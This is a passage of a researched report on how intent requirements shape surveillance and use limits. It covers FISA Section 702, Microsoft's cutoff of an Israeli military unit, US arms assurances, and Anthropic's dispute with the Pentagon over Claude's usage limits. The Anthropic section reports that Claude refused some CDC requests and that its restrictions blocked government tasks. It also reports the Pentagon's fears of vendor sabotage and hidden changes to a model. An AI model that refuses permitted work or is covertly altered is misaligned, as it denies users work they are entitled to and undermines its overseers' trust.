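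Subsection (b) of the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* contains six limits. One requires the agencies to comply with the Fourth Amendment, regardless of intent. The other five forbid only intentional acts, and most also depend on what officials know or believe.

| Forbidden if intentional | Added condition | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting a person in the United States | Officials know the person is there | Anyone in the country |
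| Targeting someone abroad to reach a person in the United States ("reverse targeting") | Reaching a "particular, known person" is the purpose | Anyone in the country |
| Targeting a U.S. person abroad | Officials reasonably believe the person is abroad | Americans overseas |
| Acquiring a message between people in the United States | Officials know that the sender and all intended recipients are there | Anyone in the country |
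| Acquiring a message that mentions a target but is not to or from one | None | Everyone |

The first ban protects foreign students and tourists, whom OpenAI's March clause leaves out. But violating it requires knowledge as well as intent. An analyst who orders collection on a phone he believes is in Karachi has not violated the ban, even if the phone's owner has moved to Chicago.

A ban on intentional targeting alone would give an agency a reason not to check where people are. Congress therefore also required procedures "reasonably designed" to limit targeting to people whom officials reasonably believe to be abroad. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the procedures call for a written, factual explanation for each phone number or email address targeted. A reviewer can reject a weak explanation without proving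 that the analyst knew the truth.

### Incidental collection and reverse targeting

If the NSA targets a courier in Karachi who phones his sister in Cleveland every Sunday, it records both sides of the calls. Recording the sister's side is incidental collection, which is lawful because the agency was targeting her brother. It stays lawful even if the analyst knew about the Sunday calls in advance, because the statute restricts whom the agency may target, not whom it may expect to overhear.

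The agency would break the reverse-targeting ban if it chose the courier to listen to his sister. The collection records might look the same whether it was interested in him or in her, with a valid foreign target and a valid reason for interest in him. An accuser would need evidence of why the analyst picked that phone.

The wording makes the ban harder to enforce. The ban applies if "the purpose" is to target the sister, while elsewhere the statute requires only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of the collection. An agency interested in both siblings could argue that listening to her was one purpose among several. The ban also protects only a "particular, known person", so it may not cover a plan to collect a whole Cleveland neighborhood's calls by targeting residents' relatives abroad.

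The ban on acquiring domestic messages has a similar gap. Officials break it only if they know, when they collect a message, that the sender and all recipients are in the United States. An automated system that cannot tell where the recipients are could gather many such messages without anyone knowing they are domestic.

ODNI estimates that the agencies had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. Its statistics do not include the number of Americans whose messages the agencies collected along with the targets'.

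### Searching for Americans afterwards

Once the agencies hold the messages, their analysts can search them using an American's name, phone number or email address. The ban on intentional targeting does not apply to these searches, because they collect nothing new. An analyst who could not have targeted the sister can enter her number and read what she wrote to her brother, if the search meets separate rules.

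Under those rules, as ODNI describes them, the analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have a specific factual basis for expecting to find it, and design the search to avoid retrieving unnecessary material. Only the first requirement concerns the analyst's purpose. A reviewer can judge the others by comparing the search with the written reason for it.

Each agency's procedures also contain presumptions for cases where an analyst does not know whether someone is American, so an analyst cannot avoid the rules by leaving the person's status unresolved. The FBI is stricter with batch searches. If one search term in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, its systems treat all 50 as searches for Americans.

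### Who checks the analysts

Congress tightened the FBI's rules in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024. Except in emergencies, an agent must get approval from a supervisor or an FBI attorney before searching for an American. The agent must also write down the facts that justify the search. Searches for elected officials, candidates or news organizations generally need the deputy director's approval. The FBI records the search term, the date, the justification and who ran the search, and the Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days.

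NSA attorneys approve Americans' identifiers before analysts use them to search the content of messages. The Justice Department later reviews all those approvals and every NSA targeting decision, while ODNI reviews a sample of the approvals. Officials must report every violation they find to the court and Congress.

The court's eleven members are federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. They review the program's procedures each year and can limit or end the government's authority. In February 2025 the court refused a new certification for collecting intelligence on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter standard for information about Americans. The government amended the procedures, and the court approved the certification in April.

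### What the reviews found

According to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*, the court rebuked the FBI in 2019 for tens of thousands of improper searches. These included more than 70,000 in March 2017 connected with security reviews of people who needed access to FBI buildings, and 6,800 that used Social Security numbers on one day that December. The problems peaked between late 2020 and early 2021. The Justice Department determined that more than 278,000 searches had violated the FBI's standards because they were not reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

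The department could reach that conclusion without deciding whether anyone intended to spy on Americans. Intent matters later, when the FBI decides what to do with the employee. The 2024 law requires "zero tolerance for willful misconduct" and escalating consequences for unintentional violations. According to a government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), the FBI immediately suspends the access of anyone involved in an improper search and refers possible intentional misconduct to its Inspection Division. The fact sheet does not include the number of referrals, and the totals for improper searches do not separate deliberate violations from mistakes.

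In this system, a violation can be "unintentional" even when the search was deliberate. FBI employees can hardly have run 70,000 building-access searches by accident, but they may have thought the rules allowed them. If a contract banned only "intentional" surveillance of Americans, an agency could call such searches honest mistakes, while a vendor could argue that officials intended every one.

In 2022, the FBI searched for 119,383 identifiers belonging to Americans. The number fell to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. ODNI attributes the lower figures largely to new technical and policy controls and to employees' caution. The fact sheet reports that 98.9 percent of the searches the Justice Department reviewed complied with the rules. If that rate applies to the 2025 total, about 80 did not comply.

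### Searches that reviewers could not count

The compliance rate covers only searches that the FBI identified as searches for Americans. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, describes a March 2025 court opinion about an FBI filtering tool that let employees look for Americans' messages without anyone counting or tracking the searches.

The problem came up again a year later. On March 17, 2026, the court issued an opinion that the government has not published. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. According to VPNLab's *Senators* (2026), WIRED reported that the court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, justifications or records. The American Prospect (2026) quotes New York Times reporting that the agencies must "re-engineer" the tools.

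If those accounts are right, an analyst could get the result of a search for an American without the system logging it as one. The fact sheet with the 98.9 percent figure is dated March 25, eight days after the opinion, and does not mention filters. The figure may be accurate for the searches it covers, but it cannot show how many searches went through the filters.

The court nevertheless approved another year of collection. In an April speech printed in the Congressional Record (2026), a senator said that the court had found "major compliance problems" and that the administration was reportedly appealing. The government's 180-day period for reviewing the opinion for release ended in September. The privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the opinion on November 24.

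### How much the word "intentionally" excused

One reading of this history is that the qualifier "intentionally" allowed the agencies to gather a great many Americans' messages lawfully, and that is fair as a description of the collection rules. With about 350,000 targets, officials can be practically certain that some will write to people in the United States, and the ban permits collecting those messages because the Americans were not the targets. Congress could have banned knowingly collecting them, but that rule would have made the program almost impossible to run because nobody can tell in advance whom a foreigner will call.

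At least one federal judge has held that the government needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for a U.S. person, even if it intercepted the messages lawfully. The ruling came from a district court in New York, in *United States v. Hasbajrami*. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* notes that the government's practice has been to search without a warrant.

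Logs and outside review exposed errors in the FBI's searches, but the ban on intentional targeting had little to do with it. Reviewers found the 278,000 violations by checking the FBI's records against the search standard. Showing that an employee intended to surveil an American would have been much harder.

Outside review was also slow, even though judges could demand classified records. The building-access searches took place in 2017, the court's rebuke came in 2019, and the worst period came after that. Congress did not write the stricter approval rules into law until 2024. A private vendor enforcing a similar ban would have less access than the Justice Department had, and would depend on the agency to record searches properly.

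### The law's status in late 2026

Section 702 has lapsed, although collection continues. Congress passed a six-week extension on April 30, with the House voting 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). Congress then failed to agree on a renewal, and the section was automatically repealed on June 12.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the law's transition rules, existing court approvals and directives remain in force until they expire, along with the bans that apply to them. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

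In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore Section 702. More than 25 civil society groups opposed adding it to the annual defense bill and asked that searches of Americans' messages require a warrant. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that negotiators had not settled the question as of November 18.

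In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would not contain Section 702's bans on intentional and reverse targeting unless its drafters included them.

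## Use limits on foreign militaries: Microsoft's cloud terms and US arms transfers

Justice Department reviewers have a legal right to read the FBI's searches of Section 702 data. A supplier to a foreign military usually has no such right and must judge its customer from outside. The State Department and Microsoft were both in this position with Israel in 2024 and 2025. The State Department assessed how Israel was using American weapons in Gaza and allowed arms transfers to continue. Microsoft assessed what an Israeli intelligence unit was doing on its servers and cut off some services.

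### The phone calls in the Netherlands

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing a vast collection of Palestinians' everyday mobile calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) describes the report as a joint investigation with the regional publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. The system collected millions of calls a day in Gaza and the West Bank, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a later Guardian story reprinted in the Irish Examiner.

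In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that a first investigation had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms, or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, with help from an outside firm. It warned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds, but the calls that The Guardian described were on Microsoft's own servers.

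Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), a September 25 message to employees from Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, described the findings so far. The reviewers had read Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but nothing the ministry stored, because Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. The records showed that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, and Smith said they supported "elements of" the reporting.

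Smith also thanked The Guardian, whose outside sources had information Microsoft could not get. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, attributes Microsoft's action to outside journalism rather than internal criticism or whistleblowing. Microsoft's terms and customer were the same in May and September, so its conclusion changed because it had better evidence.

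Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name Unit 8200 or state publicly that it had broken the terms, although the Irish Examiner reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials the week before that the unit had done so. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the inquiry in June 2026, said that the company still provided the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation.

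The surveillance may also have continued. The American Israelite's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* cites a Guardian report that Unit 8200 quickly moved the data out of the Netherlands after the first story, reportedly to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon's cloud division nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment. A year after their 2025 protest encampment at Microsoft's headquarters, organizers still wanted the company to cut its ties to the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

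### The terms Microsoft relied on

Smith said that Microsoft does not provide technology "to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians" and that its standard terms prohibit such use. The published terms are less direct. Neither the general Acceptable Use Policy nor the Code of Conduct for AI services uses the phrase "mass surveillance". The policy, in the February 2025 version of Microsoft's *For Online Services*, forbids customers to use a service illegally or "to violate the rights of others". The April 2025 version of the Code, the latest before the decision, bans "unlawful" surveillance of a person. It separately bans ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of an individual without valid consent, whether or not it is lawful.

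None of these bans depends on the user's state of mind, but some others in the Code do. For example, customers may not "intentionally misinform" people or detect the labels that mark AI-made content "with the purpose of" removing them. Another item forbids exploiting a person's age or disability with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting their behavior in a harmful way, so a customer can break it without meaning to distort anything.

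Microsoft's surveillance bans don't depend on intent or knowledge, so the company did not have to find out why Unit 8200 was keeping the calls. It still had to decide whether storing them counted as surveillance or violated anyone's rights. A lawyer for the ministry could have argued that recording a whole population is not tracking "the individual", and that Israeli law permitted it.

Under its terms, Microsoft may also limit a customer's access to its generative AI services if it has "a reasonable basis to believe" that the customer is breaking the rules, and the current terms extend this to all its AI services. For cloud storage, the policy provides for suspension after a violation, but only as far as reasonably necessary and normally with notice. Microsoft did not have to convince a judge before it acted, though the ministry could have sued if it thought Microsoft was wrong.

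Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. This put the burden of explanation on the customer, which an accuser who has to prove someone else's intent can rarely do.

### What weapons inspectors can check

The United States also attaches conditions to the weapons it supplies and checks compliance with some of those conditions through end-use monitoring. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program covers government-to-government sales, while the State Department's Blue Lantern program covers sales by American companies. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress under Section 2 of the National Security Memorandum* (2024), officials inspect weapons, take inventories and review records until the recipient disposes of the equipment. They generally monitor more sensitive equipment more closely.

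Both programs focus on keeping weapons and their technology out of the wrong hands. If an inspector finds missiles missing from a bunker without explanation, the recipient is accountable whether someone sold or lost them. But if the recipient fired the missiles, an inventory cannot show who was in the building they hit or what the commander believed about it.

On February 8, 2024, President Biden added a condition to some US arms transfers through National Security Memorandum 20 (NSM-20). The memorandum, *Safeguards and Accountability With Respect to Transferred Defense Articles and Defense Services* (White House, 2024), required countries receiving certain American-funded weapons to give "credible and reliable" written assurances that they would use them in accordance with international humanitarian law, the law of war. It exempted air defense systems and non-lethal equipment.

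The assurance did not mention intent. Some rules of humanitarian law depend on what a commander meant or knew, but others, such as the duty to take precautions to protect civilians, require care. A force can therefore break the assurance without intending to harm any civilian.

Recipients also had to promise not to "arbitrarily deny, restrict, or otherwise impede" American-backed humanitarian aid. The word "arbitrarily" makes this promise depend on the recipient's reasons. The State Department accepted that a government might lawfully restrict goods with military uses or control movement through combat zones. A government that stopped a food convoy could give one of those reasons even if it wasn't the real one.

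### The May 2024 report

Seven countries in active conflicts, including Israel, Ukraine and Iraq, gave assurances by the first deadline. In its report to Congress that May, the State Department judged all seven assurances credible and reliable, which allowed weapons transfers to continue.

The department wrote that, given how much Israel relied on American weapons, it was "reasonable to assess" that Israeli forces had used them since October 7, 2023 "in instances inconsistent with" humanitarian law "or with established best practices for mitigating civilian harm". Best practices are not law, so the statement would be true even if Israeli forces had fallen short only of best practices.

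The department reached no definitive conclusion about whether Israel had used the covered weapons in any particular strike. It had no personnel in Gaza, and Israel had answered its questions about possible civilian harm with "limited information". The department said that a reliable assessment can depend on facts that only the partner has, and that outsiders generally cannot question the soldiers and commanders involved.

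In one case, an airstrike on a home in Deir al-Balah in October 2023 reportedly killed 18 civilians, 12 of them children. Amnesty International identified fragments of an American-made munition there, but the department wrote that nobody had confirmed this. It noted that Israel's crewed attack aircraft were all American in origin and had probably taken part in incidents that raised legal concerns.

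In *Epsilon*, OFAC could apply what it had proved about the Dubai distributor to all 34 earlier shipments. The State Department could not do the same with the airstrikes, since pilots may use the same American plane for lawful and unlawful attacks on the same day. The legality of each attack depends on what the pilots and commanders knew about the target and how much civilian harm they expected.

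The department also declined to treat individual violations as proof that Israel had broken its assurance. It argued that a country could still be committed to the law overall if it investigated violations and held people accountable. Israel had opened criminal investigations, though the department knew of no prosecutions for harm to civilians since October 7.

According to the report, American intelligence agencies had "no direct indication of Israel intentionally targeting civilians", but they thought it could do more to avoid harming them. If the assurance had covered only intentional attacks on civilians, the State Department would have had little basis for saying that Israel had probably broken it. For example, Israel accepted responsibility for killing seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024 and said its forces had misidentified their vehicles. If that is true, the strike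 was not an intentional attack on civilians, though it could still have violated the duty to take precautions.

### The end of the memorandum

If the government came to doubt an assurance, NSM-20 allowed it to respond with steps ranging from "refreshing" the assurance to suspending transfers. The secretaries of state and defense could waive the requirements in extraordinary circumstances. The memorandum created no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

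Republican committee leaders had wanted National Security Memorandum 20 repealed from the start. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Risch Call For Biden, Blinken to Repeal National Security Memorandum 20* argued that its purpose was to appease critics of Israel, and cited the State Department's own statements that it imposed no new legal requirement. National Security Adviser Michael Waltz rescinded the memorandum by order on February 21, 2025, Marcus reports in *Trump rescinds Biden policy meant to block U.S. arms from being used*. Otherwise, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump rips up Biden memo aimed at Israel on rights abuses*, the Trump administration would have had to give Congress its own assessment of Israel's conduct within months. Recipients of US arms are still bound by the law of war, but the memorandum no longer requires the government to collect their promises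 or report on them.

Trump also replaced Biden's general policy on arms transfers, restoring the 2018 policy in April 2025. The Biden policy had barred a transfer if officials judged it "more likely than not" that the recipient would use the weapons in serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinstitutes 2018 Arms Trade Policy* (2025). Earlier policies had used an "actual knowledge" standard, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. In February 2026, Trump supplemented the restored policy with an order that puts commercial aims first, according to the Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities*.

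Biden's lower standard did not lead to many refusals. The Stimson Center describes his military support for Israel's campaign in Gaza as largely unconditioned. Officials who did not want to stop a transfer could decide for themselves that a violation was not "more likely than not".

### What it cost to act

The United States had strong reasons not to cut Israel off. The State Department credited the weapons with helping to deter Iran and its allies, and Israel could not easily have replaced them during a war. But on May 8, 2024, two days before the report came out, Biden said Israel would not get American support if it attacked the population centers of Rafah, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Review of an Arms Sale to Israel*. He was trying to influence a future attack, so he did not need to decide whether an earlier one had broken Israel's promises.

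Microsoft had much less to lose by acting. It disabled some subscriptions and kept selling the ministry other services, while employees and activists protested that it had done too little. But this had less effect, since the unit could move the data to another provider. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes cloud companies as having "kill switches" that can limit state surveillance, but in this case disabling the subscriptions may only have moved the surveillance elsewhere.

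An American AI vendor would find it harder to be firm with the Pentagon than Microsoft did with a foreign military, because the Pentagon is part of the vendor's own government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over its usage limits shows this difficulty. A model may also be easier to replace than a fighter jet, so the vendor could lose the contract without stopping the use it objected to.

### If the ban had covered only intentional surveillance

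If Microsoft's terms had forbidden customers to "intentionally" conduct mass surveillance of civilians, Microsoft could still have argued that Unit 8200 violated them, because nobody stores millions of phone calls a day by accident. Unit 8200 could hardly claim that it did not know whose calls it was recording, whereas the analyst with a mistaken phone number can plead an honest error.

The ministry could also have argued that it recorded everyone in order to find militants among them, so its purpose was counterterrorism and civilians' calls were a by-product. That defense raises the same unsettled question about "intentionally" as the consulate search.

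Microsoft could not have answered the ministry with its billing records. A storage bill shows how much data a customer keeps, but not what the data contains or why the customer keeps it. Emails between Microsoft's staff and the unit might have shown the purpose, although Smith did not describe their contents. If they did not show it, Microsoft would have had to rely on The Guardian's sources, whom it could not compel to testify.

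Microsoft could probably still have disabled the AI services, because its terms required only a reasonable basis to believe the customer had broken the rules, and published accounts from insiders might have provided one. Disabling the storage would have been riskier, since the policy calls for an actual violation. In either case, Microsoft would have been accusing Israeli officials of deliberate wrongdoing, and a company that wanted to keep the rest of their business would be reluctant to do that. Its first review had ended without finding a violation under terms that did not require intent, and an intent requirement would have given a cautious company another reason to stop there.

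Microsoft employees can now use an internal portal to anonymously report concerns about what customers do with the company's technology. Microsoft is also reviewing how it oversees employees who hold security clearances in some foreign countries. Like OpenAI's engineers inside the military, these employees may be legally barred from reporting what they learn.

When Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to explain itself, the actual terms required the ministry to show that it was not using the services for mass surveillance. If the ban had depended on intent, the ministry could have sent Microsoft an order describing the collection as a search for militants. Microsoft could not have checked that description because it had promised not to look at the calls.

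## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over its usage limits

Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions but kept selling it other services. After Anthropic tried to hold the US government to two limits on the use of its Claude models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Two federal courts, applying different statutes, have since reached opposite results on whether a supplier that openly insists on its terms can be such a risk.

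### The two bans

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on August 27, 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had used a version of Claude for national security work through other companies' platforms. Those companies had accepted a usage policy that was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. As Lin describes them, neither ban depended on what the user intended.

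In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memorandum later required much the same of all AI vendors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December 4 to March 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

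Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that a model might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A ban on intentional surveillance would not cover this extra collection, because no official would have intended it.

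### The deadline

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

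Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

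In two letters dated March 3, the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, section 3252 of the military code and section 4713 of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) notes in its appeal brief that it did not receive the determination behind the section 4713 notice until March 19, ten days after it had sued. Negotiations had not quite ended when the letters arrived on March 4. That day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

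### What the designation cost

Several agencies acted within hours of Trump's post. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency later issued stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. A partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

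Most of those losses remained forecasts because Lin suspended the measures on March 26. The government cited news reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

The injunction did not cover the section 4713 designation, because Congress sends challenges under the 2018 act directly to the D.C. Circuit. On April 8 that court refused to suspend the designation. Clearinghouse's database entry on the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the court, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. The designation continued to bar contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. The government did not act consistently, though. Lin cites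 news reports from about that time that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

### The Pentagon's case against vendor limits

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". On this view, Congress and the courts already limit surveillance and the use of force, and a company that adds its own limits is making military policy without answering to voters. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, made a milder version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses.

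Michael also argued that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. In a court declaration, he said the company's leaders had told the department on December 4 that it would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to a ban. A commander who needs an answer within minutes can't wait for a vendor to discuss the matter.

The third complaint was that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations, according to Michael's March 2 memorandum, the main document behind the designation. Michael later said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made the comment to a company that supplies software for operations. The Pentagon feared that a supplier with doubts about one operation might interfere with another. Michael also worried that a new version of the model could contain changes that are hard to detect, since even developers cannot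 fully explain how such a model reaches its answers.

Claude had already refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The Pentagon could not solve the problem by declining to buy from Anthropic, because defense contractors might build Claude into their own products.

### Anthropic's answers

Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Before the designation, he told the department that the company did not object to the use its executive had asked about. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job.

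Anthropic had offered the telephone call as a way to get an exception to its bans on the two uses. Without that offer, both uses would have been off limits and a commander would be no better off, so Michael's complaint is really about the bans.

Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. It gave evidence that it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then stopped arguing that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle and argued instead that the company might hide something in a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model and decides when to install it.

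This evidence does more to ease the fear of sabotage than the fear of refusals. A model trained to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them after delivery, without further action by its developer. The CDC's trouble came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it, but an official planning an operation may not have time to wait for a fix.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

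| | Section 3252, applied by Judge Lin | Section 4713, applied by the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| With what result | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" the system's use | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" the product's use |

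Section 3252 requires the government to classify the supplier as an adversary of the country, and its word "subvert" suggests working against the buyer from within. Section 4713 covers anyone and uses the word "manipulate," which in one sense doesn't require a bad purpose.

### The California ruling

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, not at a company's public position on contract terms. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth had declared that nothing less intrusive would work, but no document showed that anyone had considered an alternative, such as ordinary procurement rules.

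Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post, and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum as one reason its risk had grown. The government replied that it would have done the same because Anthropic refused the contract term, even if the company had made no public statements. Lin pointed out that the same limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. She thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act and Michael's "very close" email were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

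Lin vacated the section 3252 designation and ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims, though not against every agency it had sued. She left the Pentagon free to choose another AI vendor. The government had already conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Anthropic therefore proved what government officials had in mind, as a vendor would have to do to enforce a restriction that depends on intent. But it had unusually good evidence, because the officials had announced their reasons on social media and the government had to give the court the record behind its decision. An analyst who runs a forbidden search is unlikely to state the reason publicly.

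### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel voted 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. These had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from performing tasks for government users, and the dispute over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

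Anthropic had argued that the 2018 act was written to counter hostile states and other bad actors, so the acts it lists imply ill intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority answered that to "manipulate" can mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" can mean "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, what counts is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, calls the precedent troubling.

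The statute's wording gives the majority some support. "Maliciously" modifies only the introduction of an unwanted function, and a person can extract data for many reasons, so Congress may have required malice there but not elsewhere. But if an innocent change to a product's design counts as manipulation, it is hard to see why Congress mentioned malice at all. The dictionary definition is also very broad, since every software company skillfully arranges its own product.

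The court rejected the First Amendment claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions about AI regulation. It rejected the due process claim because the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterward. Lin, by contrast, had held that the Pentagon owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, at least in writing, before the section 3252 designation. The two courts saw much the same public statements but drew different conclusions about the government's motive, which suggests that it would be hard to prove an official's intent from a search log.

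At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion, called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and Lin concluded that the government's case came down to trust.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

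Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson used the same methods of interpretation and the law's legislative history to conclude that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors". CCIA quotes her as saying that the statute covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A company does not act deceptively when it publishes its restrictions and argues for them openly.

Her main objection was that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product. Katsas could answer that Congress gave that judgment to the department and that courts should be slow to overrule it on national security. Even so, the statute's definition, read the majority's way, does little to restrain the department, because almost any enforceable limit would satisfy it.

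### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit panel to reconsider its ruling or the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argues that the Pentagon skipped the advance notice that Congress required. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, was among those who urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

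The case was still open in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides asked the judges to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

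### What a vendor risks by enforcing its terms

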